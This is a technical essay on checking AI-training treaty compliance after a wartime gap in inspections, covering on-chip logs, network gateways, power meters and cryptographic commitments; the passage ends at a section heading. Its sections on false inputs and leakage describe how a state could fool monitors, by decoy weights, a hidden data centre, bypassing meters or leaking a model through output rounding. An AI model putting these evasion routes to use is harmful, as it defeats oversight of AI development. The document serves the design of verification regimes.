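# Tamper-evident and escrowed records for verifying AI development after hostilities

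## What delayed verification has to prove

Delayed verification means checking a state's conduct after a period when outsiders could not observe it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the need could arise if open hostilities broke out between parties to a treaty limiting how states train AI models. Inspectors would leave, AI work would continue unobserved, and the inspectors would return once the fighting ended. Records that the inspected state sealed or cryptographically fixed during the fighting might show them what happened while they were away. No treaty of this kind is in force, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a recording system for AI. The ideas come partly from cryptography and nuclear safeguards, and partly from AI verification, a young research field that studies how one state could check another's use of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train large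 models.

The field concentrates on chips because they are physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can place verifiable controls on computing hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. A rule about hardware needs a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one common form, the compute threshold, which a treaty can state as total computation or as processing speed. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.

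After a long absence, the choice between total computation and computing speed matters a good deal. Speed depends on how many chips a site holds, which returning inspectors can count. They can't determine the past total by looking at the machines, which look the same whether they spent the war training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### A worked example

Suppose two rival states have agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them has declared 20,000 AI chips. Hostilities then begin, and the inspectors leave for 500 days (the "break"). Each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real training runs stay well below a chip's peak speed, and this rate is 40% of the peak that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

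| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole site | 20,000 × 4×10¹⁴ | 8×10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Capacity over the break | 8×10¹⁸ × 500 days × 86,400 seconds | about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Time for one forbidden run | 10²⁵ ÷ 8×10¹⁸ | about 14.5 days |
| Share of total capacity | 14.5 ÷ 500 | 2.9% |

The state could use the whole site for the forbidden run for about two weeks, or it could use about 580 chips for the full 500 days and leave the other 19,420 to permitted work, assuming the smaller group runs just as efficiently. The longer the break, the smaller the share of capacity the run needs. In a 100-day break, the same run would take up 14.5% of capacity, which is much harder to hide.

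The 10²⁵ FLOP limit comes from the European Union's AI Act, which uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the criticism that more efficient training has made this figure "structurally obsolete", since developers can now get strong reasoning from far less computation. If negotiators lowered the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP in response, the forbidden run would take the example site about 35 hours, or 0.29% of the break.

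### Why ordinary monitoring stops working

Peacetime verification designs depend on inspectors having access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras, and they stress that this access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. If hostilities cut off that access, verification has to rely on the tools, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of them need years of research and development. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a fairly optimistic assessment of checking AI hardware, but it calls for methods that work "given inspection access".

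Shavit's proposal depends heavily on regular inspections. His chips would occasionally save a trace of what they were computing, and inspectors would periodically examine a random sample of chips. He calculates sample sizes meant to catch a forbidden run within 30 days. On that schedule, inspectors would miss sixteen rounds during a 500-day break.

Remote monitoring has a similar weakness. Harack and colleagues sketch a data centre in a shipping container, which a military could hide anywhere as long as its sensors stayed in digital contact with the other side. If contact was lost for more than an agreed number of seconds, the military would have to bring the container in for reinspection. In a war, links fail for many reasons, and no army will send its computers to the enemy to be inspected.

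Hostilities also make it harder to treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, an inference on which peacetime verification depends. Shavit compares such a refusal to a company's refusal to open its books to an auditor. But a state at war has good reasons to refuse, so the other side can infer very little from it. Harack and colleagues point out, for example, that the locations of militarily important chips could help an attacker. Satellites and spies keep working, but Harack and colleagues judge that unilateral methods reveal the broad shape of a rival's computing and power infrastructure and cannot reliably establish what the computers did.

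Delayed verification is workable, at least in theory, because the steps of verification need not happen together. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a state follows or breaks the rule, when it commits itself to an account of what it did, when the other side can check that account, and when enforcement happens. They have in mind gaps that arise from technical limits or from the use of a special checking facility. A war would stretch the gap before checking to months or years, but a state can still commit to its account while the inspectors are away.

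### What the records consist of

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a long series of small steps. Developers routinely save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint often also includes the working state of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the adjustments. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a training transcript as the training data in order, the settings needed to reproduce the run (random seeds included), and the series of checkpoints ending in the finished model. An inspector with a transcript can in principle start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps, and see whether they produce the next one.

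Re-running all the computation to check a training transcript is possible in principle but impractical. In the example, the inspecting party would need 20,000 chips of its own for another 500 days to repeat everything done during the break. A transcript is also easy to fake if nobody constrains it. Choi and colleagues note that a cheat could declare that training began from the finished model.

Transcripts also contain a state's most valuable secrets, so it will not hand them over during a war. Cryptography lets the state commit to a transcript's contents without disclosing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. The state mixes a secret random number into the transcript, so that rivals cannot test guesses, and publishes the hash of the result. This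 commitment reveals nothing useful, but it prevents the state from swapping the transcript for another. To open the commitment, the state later discloses the file and shows that the hash matches. A single hash can commit a state to millions of records through a structure called a Merkle tree.

A signer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. A signature from a key inside a chip is therefore evidence that the record came from that chip, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

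Neither tool has any bearing on truth. A state can hash and sign a fabricated transcript as easily as a real one.

### Five links

A scheme that uses these tools across a break needs five things to go right.

- Capture: while the chips run, some device or program writes down what they do. This fails if the state switches the recorder off, routes work around it or feeds it false inputs.
- Commitment: the state fixes each record by publishing its hash or passing it to the other side. This fails if the record was already false when the state hashed it.
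- Dating: something outside the state's control shows that the commitment existed by a certain day. Without it, the state could write a clean history in the last week of the war and backdate it.
- Custody: the records, and any keys that unlock them, survive until the inspectors return. Fire, a missile strike, a lost key or deliberate deletion can each break this link.
- Checking: the inspectors open the commitments and test the records against one another and against recomputed samples. This fails if the tests cannot tell a good forgery from the real thing, or if the state declines to open what it committed to.

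Custody is harder here than in peacetime plans because the records must be kept for longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a state might keep sensitive stored data for perhaps days, especially if nothing looks amiss. In the example, the records from the first week have to last for 500 days, plus the time checking takes.

Delayed verification also depends on how the recording equipment is protected. Tamper-proof equipment resists interference. Tamper-evident equipment does not prevent interference but shows marks of it afterwards, and the fear of discovery may or may not deter it. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its defences, though most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection.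 Baker and colleagues write that unless a tamper-evident device is also tamper-proof, inspectors have to examine random samples for signs of tampering.

During a break in inspections, the inspected state has this unlimited access, so tamper-evidence is the more realistic aim. It also works after a delay, since a broken seal will still be broken when the inspectors return. Destroyed equipment is harder to judge, because the remains may not show whether shelling destroyed a recorder or its owner did and blamed the shelling.

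### Correct records and complete records

If all five links hold and the returning inspectors find that every log entry is authentic, they have established correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true. They may still lack completeness, meaning that the state declared everything it had to.

Baker and colleagues build their account of AI verification on this distinction. They divide the task into four subgoals, whose labels recur throughout the field:

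| Subgoal | What the inspecting party has to establish | A violation in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of chips took place as described | The state describes the forbidden run as weather modelling |
| 1.B | Declared uses complied with the rules | The state openly logs a run of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and hopes that nobody adds up the total |
| 2.A | Declared sites did no undeclared work | The 20,000 chips run the forbidden job for 14.5 days that the log shows as idle |
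| 2.B | No undeclared sites or large scattered stocks of chips exist | The run takes place in a data centre that the inspectors have never heard of |

A state that wants to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. Baker and colleagues note that violations too small to notice can also add up across subgoals. For example, a state might do half of a forbidden run at its declared site and half at a hidden one. They propose a safety margin, such as checking each part against half the overall limit.

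Good logs help with 1.A and 1.B, and can help with 2.A if they cover everything a site does. They don't help with 2.B, because even a perfect log of declared runs contains no information about a data centre that keeps no log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre so that an auditor can challenge it afterwards. The paper aims at 1.A and 2.A, assumes that somebody physically monitors the site, and explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources.

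Checking the log more diligently does not close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number that auditors pick at random. If the forbidden run accounts for 2.9% of the entries in the example and all of those entries are falsified, checking 100 random records would have about a 95% chance of exposing it, provided that a false record always fails its test. If the run took place at an unlogged site, p is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many records the auditors check.

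A longer break in inspections also lets a hidden site do the same amount of computation with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues count a cluster as large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. That cut-off is reasonable when inspectors visit regularly, but over 500 days, about 580 chips of the kind in the example are enough for 10²⁵ FLOP.

Completeness is hard to show because, as Harack and colleagues observe, a state can easily demonstrate that something exists but has great difficulty demonstrating that something does not. The best approach they identify relies on computing power being finite. The more of a known stock of chips the state can account for, the less computing power remains for anything else. Scher and Thiergart make the same argument for a single data centre, whose operator would show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

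In the example, that means accounting for more than 97.1% of 500 days on 20,000 chips, a demanding standard for a country at war. If a country claimed a two-week power cut that nobody could confirm, the unaccounted time would be within half a day of enough for the whole run. The argument also covers only chips that the inspectors know about, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the accounting misleading.

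### What the inspectors want to know

On their return the inspectors have three questions. Did a forbidden run take place? How large was it? Does the resulting model still exist?

A single authentic trace of a forbidden run proves that it took place, but verifiers can conclude that there was no such run only if they have met all four subgoals at once.

The size of a training run is hard to establish because a trace shows only how far training had progressed when the chip saved it. Shavit points out that a trace from before the limit is not incriminating, since the developer could have stopped there, and that finding one from just after the limit would take luck. He therefore offers a guarantee only for runs of at least twice the limit. For the example site, that threshold is 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or 29 days of work.

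The other side may care most about whether the model still exists, and records help least with that question. Shavit projects that a run of almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with 280 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 560 gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues quote 90 dollars for a drive with more than three times that capacity. Shavit accepts that the owner of a forbidden model can copy it undetectably. Inspectors who hold the hash of the final checkpoint could recognise an exact copy if they found one, but changing a single parameter would change the hash.

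## Recording what AI chips did

Inspectors who return after a break can check only the activity that was recorded while they were away. Researchers have proposed recording AI work at three points: inside the chips, on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, and on the power supply. Records made inside a chip are the most detailed but the hardest for a rival state to trust. Power meters are much simpler, but they can't show which model the chips were training.

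The designers mostly planned for peacetime inspections. A break in inspections raises extra questions about each kind of equipment: who repairs it after the inspectors leave, what evidence remains if someone unplugs it or a missile hits it, and whether it can run unattended for roughly the 500 days in the worked example.

### Logging inside the chip

Developers split a large model's weights across many chips because no single chip's memory can hold them all. Each chip updates its own fragment at every training step. Shavit proposes using these fragments as fingerprints of the training run. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) would briefly freeze the chip, copy the fragment to the owner's storage and compute its hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

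Shavit's calculations assume one copy per chip every ten days on average. Over the 500-day break, the 20,000 chips in the example would produce about a million hashes, or 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each. The owner also has to keep the fragments, since inspectors will later ask for the one that matches a given hash.

The chip can store the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, so nothing leaves the site until an inspector arrives. Or it can sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspecting party trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Only on-chip storage makes sense in a war. If chips had to wait for a reply from an enemy server, cutting the link would halt every monitored chip in the country, and no government would accept that.

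With on-chip storage, the log needs no separate device and keeps running for as long as the chip does, but a state can destroy the evidence by getting rid of the chips. Suppose the example state trains a model with twice the permitted computation, the smallest violation for which Shavit offers a guarantee. Only copies from the second half of the run would then be incriminating. If the state uses all 20,000 chips for 29 days, about 77% of them will hold at least one incriminating hash, and it would have to get rid of some 15,300 chips. If it uses 1,160 chips for the full 500 days, each will hold about 25 incriminating hashes, but the state would only have to lose those 1,160 chips, or 5.8% of its stock, and could blame the loss on shelling. Shavit suggests an investigation when an owner reports large numbers of chips destroyed. He expects such reports to be rare, but they would not be rare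 in a war.

The inspecting party also has to trust whoever signs the firmware. Chips would not run unsigned versions, and chipmakers would sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But a state at war could order a domestic chipmaker to sign a version that logs nothing, and Shavit acknowledges that such collusion would create additional problems. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he accepts that some chips would need exemptions for now.

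Since 2023 the idea has changed form and lost some support. Baker and colleagues still include on-chip methods among their six approaches to verification, mainly as certificates, signed by the chip, that particular code and data produced a particular model. They report that a limited open-source version exists, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

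Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) recommends that the field give much lower priority to chips that two rival states would both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft instead favours equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres from outside.

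### Fingerprinting network traffic

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, the Secure Gateway Device, which would sit where a data centre's internal network connects to outside networks. It would go just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so it would usually handle readable data. The gateway would hash the traffic and make it hard for the operator to smuggle out the results of undeclared work alongside permitted data.

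Network traffic travels in packets, each consisting of a payload (the content) and headers (delivery information). The gateway would process outgoing packets as follows:

1. Each side supplies a device that generates random numbers. Both devices commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The devices do this in bulk beforehand to avoid delaying traffic.
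2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite header fields that the sender could otherwise fill freely. An operator could hide a message in such fields, for example by choosing one port number over another.
3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
4. A processor that the inspecting party trusts hashes the payloads of an agreed number of packets together. It sends out only the hash, over a dedicated optical fibre.

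The operator keeps the payloads and has to produce them if auditors later pick that hash for a random check.

Each side would distrust the other's processors, so the design lets each monitor the other through passive optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fibre that divide one beam of light into two identical signals. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspecting party, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator also re-times the outgoing hashes in case their timing carries a hidden signal, and the inspecting party's equipment uses a second splitter to confirm that the hashes were not altered. The two sides need to agree only that the splitters contain nothing but glass, which they can check with a microscope.

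Cankaya and colleagues write that the gateway design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100 gigabits on a typical data-centre link. The components are more mature. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of specialised taps to monitor trading traffic. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. This is the builders' own account, and it gives no results.

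Recording traffic at a data centre's boundary is poorly suited to verifying a treaty about training, because training generates enormous traffic between chips but little of it has to leave the building until the model is finished. Inspectors would have to rule out a hidden training run indirectly, by using random checks to show that the chips were so busy answering customers that they had no time for one. Taps on the internal cables could capture the exchange of training updates directly, though they would probably have to record random samples because the traffic is too heavy to capture in full. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that boundary taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of a data centre and internal optical taps roughly 0.2% to 1.5%.

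#### What could still leak

Some information would get past the gateway inside legitimate answers. Auditors who re-run a customer's request have to tolerate slight deviations in the output caused by rounding differences, and an operator could encode data in those deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second and a cheating operator controls every output. The leak would then be about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and they cite evidence that this is practical for models answering customers.

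The example site has a tenth as many chips, so it could leak at most about 4 megabits per second. At that rate, the 560-gigabyte forbidden model would leak in 13 days. Even at a rate forty times slower, almost all of it would leak over a 500-day break. Leakage limits that seem tight when auditors visit every month are therefore much too loose for a long absence.

#### The gateway during a break

During a war, a member of staff could carry a model out on a disk without needing to leak it through the gateway, so the design depends on someone guarding the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* specifies what needs continuous monitoring: who enters and what equipment they touch, radio and acoustic signals from the servers, the cabling of the taps, and the outer perimeter. When the inspectors leave, the state under suspicion does all of this monitoring itself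 unless a neutral party stays.

The equipment would also be hard to maintain during a war. The inspecting party supplies the hash processor and would not trust a replacement from anyone else, so one fault could end the record for the rest of the war. Because all traffic passes through the gateway, a breakdown would force the operator to bypass it or take the site offline. If a passive tap failed, traffic would continue but go unrecorded. The operator's security staff might also disconnect the equipment before it fails, since few armies would leave enemy-built electronics running in a data centre they depend on.

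In peacetime, the inspecting party would notice at once if hashes stopped arriving, but in a war a dead link is little evidence of cheating. The design also relies on each side recording when hashes reach it, so once the link is down the inspecting party can't date new hashes independently. The hashes would have to accumulate at the site, where a single strike could destroy them together with the payloads.

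### Power meters and other analog sensors

An analog sensor measures a physical effect of computation, such as power consumption, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Under an agreement, inspectors could install power meters on server racks or individual chips. Baker and colleagues would use the readings to estimate how much computation took place and compare it with the declared work. Unexplained power use could indicate a hidden job, as could a declared job that ran more slowly than expected.

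Power metering works well against crude cheating. If the example state ran its forbidden job on the whole site for 14.5 days and logged the site as idle, the meters would show it running at full power. A smaller job is much harder to detect. The 580 chips that could complete the run over 500 days make up 2.9% of the site, so they would add no more than about 3% to its power use. Baker and colleagues caution that measurements from outside the chip are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. A meter on every rack would reduce the uncertainty. At 32 chips to a rack, the job would fill about 18 racks that should be idle.

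A careful cheater would log those racks as running permitted work, and inspectors would then have to identify the kind of computation from its power use. Power readings can sometimes distinguish training from answering customers' queries, but Baker and colleagues consider the method too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of training. Amodo lists power analysis among its current projects.

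Both sides have to trust these devices. The inspecting party worries that the owner will tamper with them, and the owner worries that they contain hidden spying or sabotage functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple open design, take apart randomly chosen units, and seal the rest in cases that show whether they have been opened. The devices could also stay off any network, so that no readings leave the site until inspectors collect them.

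A sealed meter is probably the best of the three kinds of recorder for running unattended. It needs no outside link and produces little data, and losing one meter does not affect the others. It can still fail or drift out of calibration, and a 3% drift would be enough to hide the 580 chips. It also needs a battery. Without one, an owner could cut the mains, run the chips from a generator, and leave a gap in the record that looks like a power cut.

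### How much storage the records need

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for a year of records from a data centre with 100,000 chips answering customers' requests at full speed. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each token leaves the site in about 200 bytes of text, nearly all of it formatting. They price a 28-terabyte disk at €500. The table applies the same price to the example site and to the other kinds of record.

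For the checkpoints, it assumes a model with a trillion parameters that trains for a year. A common training set-up stores a two-byte working copy of each parameter, a four-byte precise copy, and two four-byte running averages for the optimizer. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes (TB) per checkpoint. One petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Record | Calculation | Volume | Cost of disks |
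|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic, 100,000 chips, one year | 2×10⁸ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 3.15×10⁷ seconds | about 1,260 PB | €22.5 million |
| Hashes of that traffic, one per token | 2×10⁸ per second × 32 bytes × 3.15×10⁷ seconds | about 200 PB | €3.6 million |
| Outgoing traffic, example site, 500 days | 4×10⁷ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 4.32×10⁷ seconds | about 346 PB | €6.2 million |
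| Hourly checkpoints, one year | 8,760 × 14 TB | about 123 PB | €2.2 million |
| Daily checkpoints, one year | 365 × 14 TB | about 5 PB | €91,000 |
| Weight fragments from on-chip logging, example site, 500 days | 1 million × 80 gigabytes (an H100's full memory) | at most 80 PB | €1.4 million |
| Power readings, example site, 500 days | 625 racks × 8 bytes per second × 4.32×10⁷ seconds | about 216 gigabytes | one disk |

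These volumes are large, but storing them is affordable. At $30,000 each, the example site's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, so storing all the site's outgoing traffic would add about 1% to that. Keeping a second copy at another location would double the storage cost.

The traffic figures are also deliberately pessimistic. Hashing 150 one-token packets at a time would cut the 200 petabytes of hashes to about 1.3 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues expect that compression and leaving out repeated formatting could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude. But an operator that discards the formatting must be able to rebuild it byte for byte, or the payload will no longer match its hash.

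The storage needed for checkpoints depends mainly on how often the developer saves them. Daily checkpoints take little space, but an inspector re-running the training between two of them would have to repeat a full day's work by the original cluster. Hourly checkpoints would reduce that to an hour's work. Saving only the working copy of the parameters would shrink each checkpoint from 14 terabytes to 2, but without the optimizer's state the inspector could not repeat the training steps faithfully.

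### False inputs

A recorder can work perfectly and still leave a misleading record, because it registers only what reaches it. Hashing and signing the record do not prevent this, since both work equally well on a false reading. A cheat may do better to leave the recorder alone and change what reaches it, especially if inspectors will later examine the recorder's seals.

On-chip logging depends on the firmware copying the right part of memory. An owner could put a decoy there and keep the real weights somewhere else, or store them in scrambled form. Shavit suggests logging the program as well, so that inspectors can work out where the program kept the weights. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still list disguised weights among the unsolved problems of on-chip verification.

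A state could get around the gateway by using a second data centre that the inspectors don't know about. The hidden site would compute answers for the declared site's customers and send them to the declared site, concealed among incoming requests. The gateway would not prevent this, because Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on what an operator can hide in incoming traffic. The declared site would then pass the answers on to the customers while its own chips trained the forbidden model. The hashes would be genuine and the answers would match when auditors recomputed them, so the auditors would be wrong only about which chips had produced the answers.

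A power meter is easier to bypass. The owner can run a second cable to the chips from a generator, and the meter's reading will be correct but close to zero because almost no power is passing through it.

Combining recorders makes it harder to fake their inputs, because the false inputs have to agree with one another. In the scheme with the hidden data centre, the declared site's power readings would have to look like those of chips answering customers, and any weights its chips logged would have to belong to a permitted model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests another check, in which a device requests data that a machine should be holding in its memory and times the reply. This tests the machine directly, but it requires a trusted device at the site to issue unpredictable requests, and that device would need the same protection as the gateway.

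The same draft warns that a state can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the monitoring equipment. During a break, it could also rehearse on the installed equipment and attribute any damage to the war.

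## Committing to datasets, checkpoints and logs without revealing them

A state at war can publish hashes of its records to assure its rival that nobody is rewriting them, while keeping the records themselves secret. But inspectors can later ask only about units that the state hashed separately, so the two sides must agree on those units before the break begins.

### The formal definition

With a secret random number r, the commitment to a record m is

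C = H(r ‖ m)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits long, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. An inspector who later receives r and m can recompute C. A sound commitment has two properties:

- Hiding: nobody who sees only C can feasibly learn anything about m.
- Binding: the state cannot feasibly find a different record m′, with some number r′, that gives the same C.

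The random number needs a fixed length. Otherwise the state could commit to "12" followed by "345" and later open it as "123" followed by "45".

A hash without the random number would still be binding, but it would not hide a record that a rival can guess. Suppose the state commits every night to the number of chips that trained models that day, between 0 and 20,000. A rival could find the number by hashing all 20,001 possibilities in under a second. With a 256-bit random number in front, the rival would have to try each possibility with 2²⁵⁶ different random numbers. Every record needs a new random number, because opening one record would otherwise reveal the number that protects the rest.

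The two sides also need to agree on an exact file format, since the same model saved in two ways gives two hashes. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) round a small model's parameters to eight decimal places before committing to them. Rounding avoids false alarms, but it is less strict than hashing the stored bytes, because two models that differ only in the ninth decimal place can share a commitment.

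### Opening one record out of many

Suppose the state has four daily logs, m₁ to m₄, each with its own random number. It builds a Merkle tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each log with its random number to get four leaves: a₁ = H(r₁ ‖ m₁), and so on up to a₄.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs: b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄).
3. It hashes those two results to get the root, R = H(b₁ ‖ b₂), and publishes only R.

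After the war, an inspector asks for the third day's log. The state supplies m₃, r₃, a₄ and b₁. The inspector computes a₃ from the log and its random number, then b₂ from a₃ and a₄, then the root from b₁ and b₂, and compares the root with the published R. If the state had altered the log, a₃ would be different, and so would b₂ and the root. Cryptographers call a₄ and b₁ an inclusion proof. The proof contains one hash per level, so for a tree with a million leaves it contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

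The inspector learns nothing about the other three days if their leaves contain random numbers. The proof includes a₄, so without r₄ the inspector could test guesses about the fourth day. Some published designs omit the random numbers. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), the verifying party checks a list with a plain hash of every training item. Anyone with that list could find out whether the dataset contains a particular public book.

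### Choosing the leaves

A leaf is the smallest unit that the state can open by itself.

| Record | Content of one leaf | What inspectors can later ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One document, with its source and its position in the training order | Did the state declare this document, where did it come from, and when did the model see it? |
| Dataset | One batch, the group of examples behind a single training step | What did the model see at step 40,000? |
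| Checkpoints | One checkpoint, its step number, and a list of the data used before the next one | Does re-running the training from here give the next checkpoint? |
| Compute log | One day's total | How much computing did the state declare that day? |
| Compute log | One chip for one hour | What was this chip doing on a particular night? |

#### Datasets

Including more information in each leaf lets a verifier check more about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with its source, licence and a digest of the preprocessing. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training by re-running parts of it, numbers the items before hashing them, so that the root also fixes their order. Order matters because training on the same documents in a different order produces a different model.

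Choi and colleagues tie the dataset to the training run. They hash every data item and derive the run's random seed from the hashes, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would change both, so a state could not train on one dataset and afterwards attach a cleaner one to the same checkpoints. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated during the run, so the state would have to commit to each batch as it appears. Choi and colleagues also concede that a trainer could add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments without detection.

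#### Checkpoints

Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, joins the checkpoints in a binary tree, which keeps the proofs short when inspectors pick a few checkpoints. Each checkpoint's part of the tree contains the weights, the step number, the optimizer's state and the list of data used. Because inspectors need everything within a checkpoint at once, nodes there can have more than two children. Using four children instead of two saves about a third of the storage.

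Berghoff points out that a trainer could commit to a false step number, declaring an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but taking many more, using undeclared data. Only re-running the training between those checkpoints would expose the lie.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces storage by committing to the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data) under one root, then keeping a random sample and deleting the rest. If a state did this during a war, inspectors could not go back and examine whichever week later looked suspicious. Storing daily checkpoints is cheap enough that a treaty could reasonably require the state to keep them all.

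#### Compute logs

A log grows every day, so the state can't wait until the end of the war to build a single tree. A hash chain links the days together. Each day's hash covers the new entry and the previous day's hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

If the state later removes the entry for day 212, every hash from that day onwards changes. The state could hide the removal by recomputing the chain from day 212, unless somebody outside its control already holds a later hash.

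Xu and colleagues use such a chain to record the batch, the test results and a commitment to the parameters at each training step. But their ledger builds its dataset root from document identifiers, so a trainer could change a document's text without changing the root. The leaves should contain hashes of the text instead.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) sign each link in their chain with a single-use key, then replace it with a new key derived from it. The derivation can't be reversed, so a thief who steals the key on day 300 can forge later entries but not earlier ones. This is useful if an enemy or a rogue official seizes the machine halfway through a war, but much less useful against the state that owns the machine. In the faster version, the keys sit inside a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy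 or alter this program, but an intelligence service with 500 days to work on it might well succeed.

### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

All these trees let a state prove that it declared something. Inspectors will often want to know whether the state left something out, and arms-control researchers have designed a tree that can show this for places on a map. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way for North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets. North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start of talks and reveal the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

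The design lays a grid over North Korea from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east. Its points are one minute of arc apart, or roughly a mile, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point has its own fixed leaf in the tree. Its two grid coordinates, written in binary and joined, make an 18-digit string, and each digit gives a left or right turn on the way down from the root. North Korea would publish only the root.

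#### Empty leaves

Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to declare between 100 and 200 sites, so more than 99.8% of the leaves would be empty. An empty leaf still contains a commitment to the statement that there is no site at that point. As long as the commitment includes a random number, outsiders can't tell an empty leaf from the leaf for a missile base.

Suppose American analysts see suspicious activity at a site. They send North Korea the coordinates, which match exactly one leaf, and North Korea opens it. If the leaf lists a site, the two governments plan an inspection. If it is empty, North Korea has proved that it declared nothing there and can no longer claim that it had. Philippe and colleagues call for a special inspection in that case, because the place may still hold a weapons plant. With an ordinary list of 150 committed sites, North Korea would have to open all 150 to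 prove that one place was missing.

#### Layers and chains

North Korea could also reveal each leaf's contents in stages, disclosing that a site exists months before it discloses what is there. The outer message contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of an inner message that lists warheads, missiles and amounts of uranium and plutonium. The inner message needs its own random number because warhead counts are easy to guess. The outer message also includes a number supplied by the inspectors, which shows that the commitment is no older than that number.

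For declarations that change over time, the state would sign a new commitment every period, and the signature would cover a hash of the previous one. This hash chain, the same as in the compute log, binds the state to its entire history of declarations. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already argued for committing early, because a state could later use the old records to show where a particular warhead came from. Both papers describe designs, and the sample hashes in the 2019 article belong to an invented storage site.

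### A leaf for every chip and every hour

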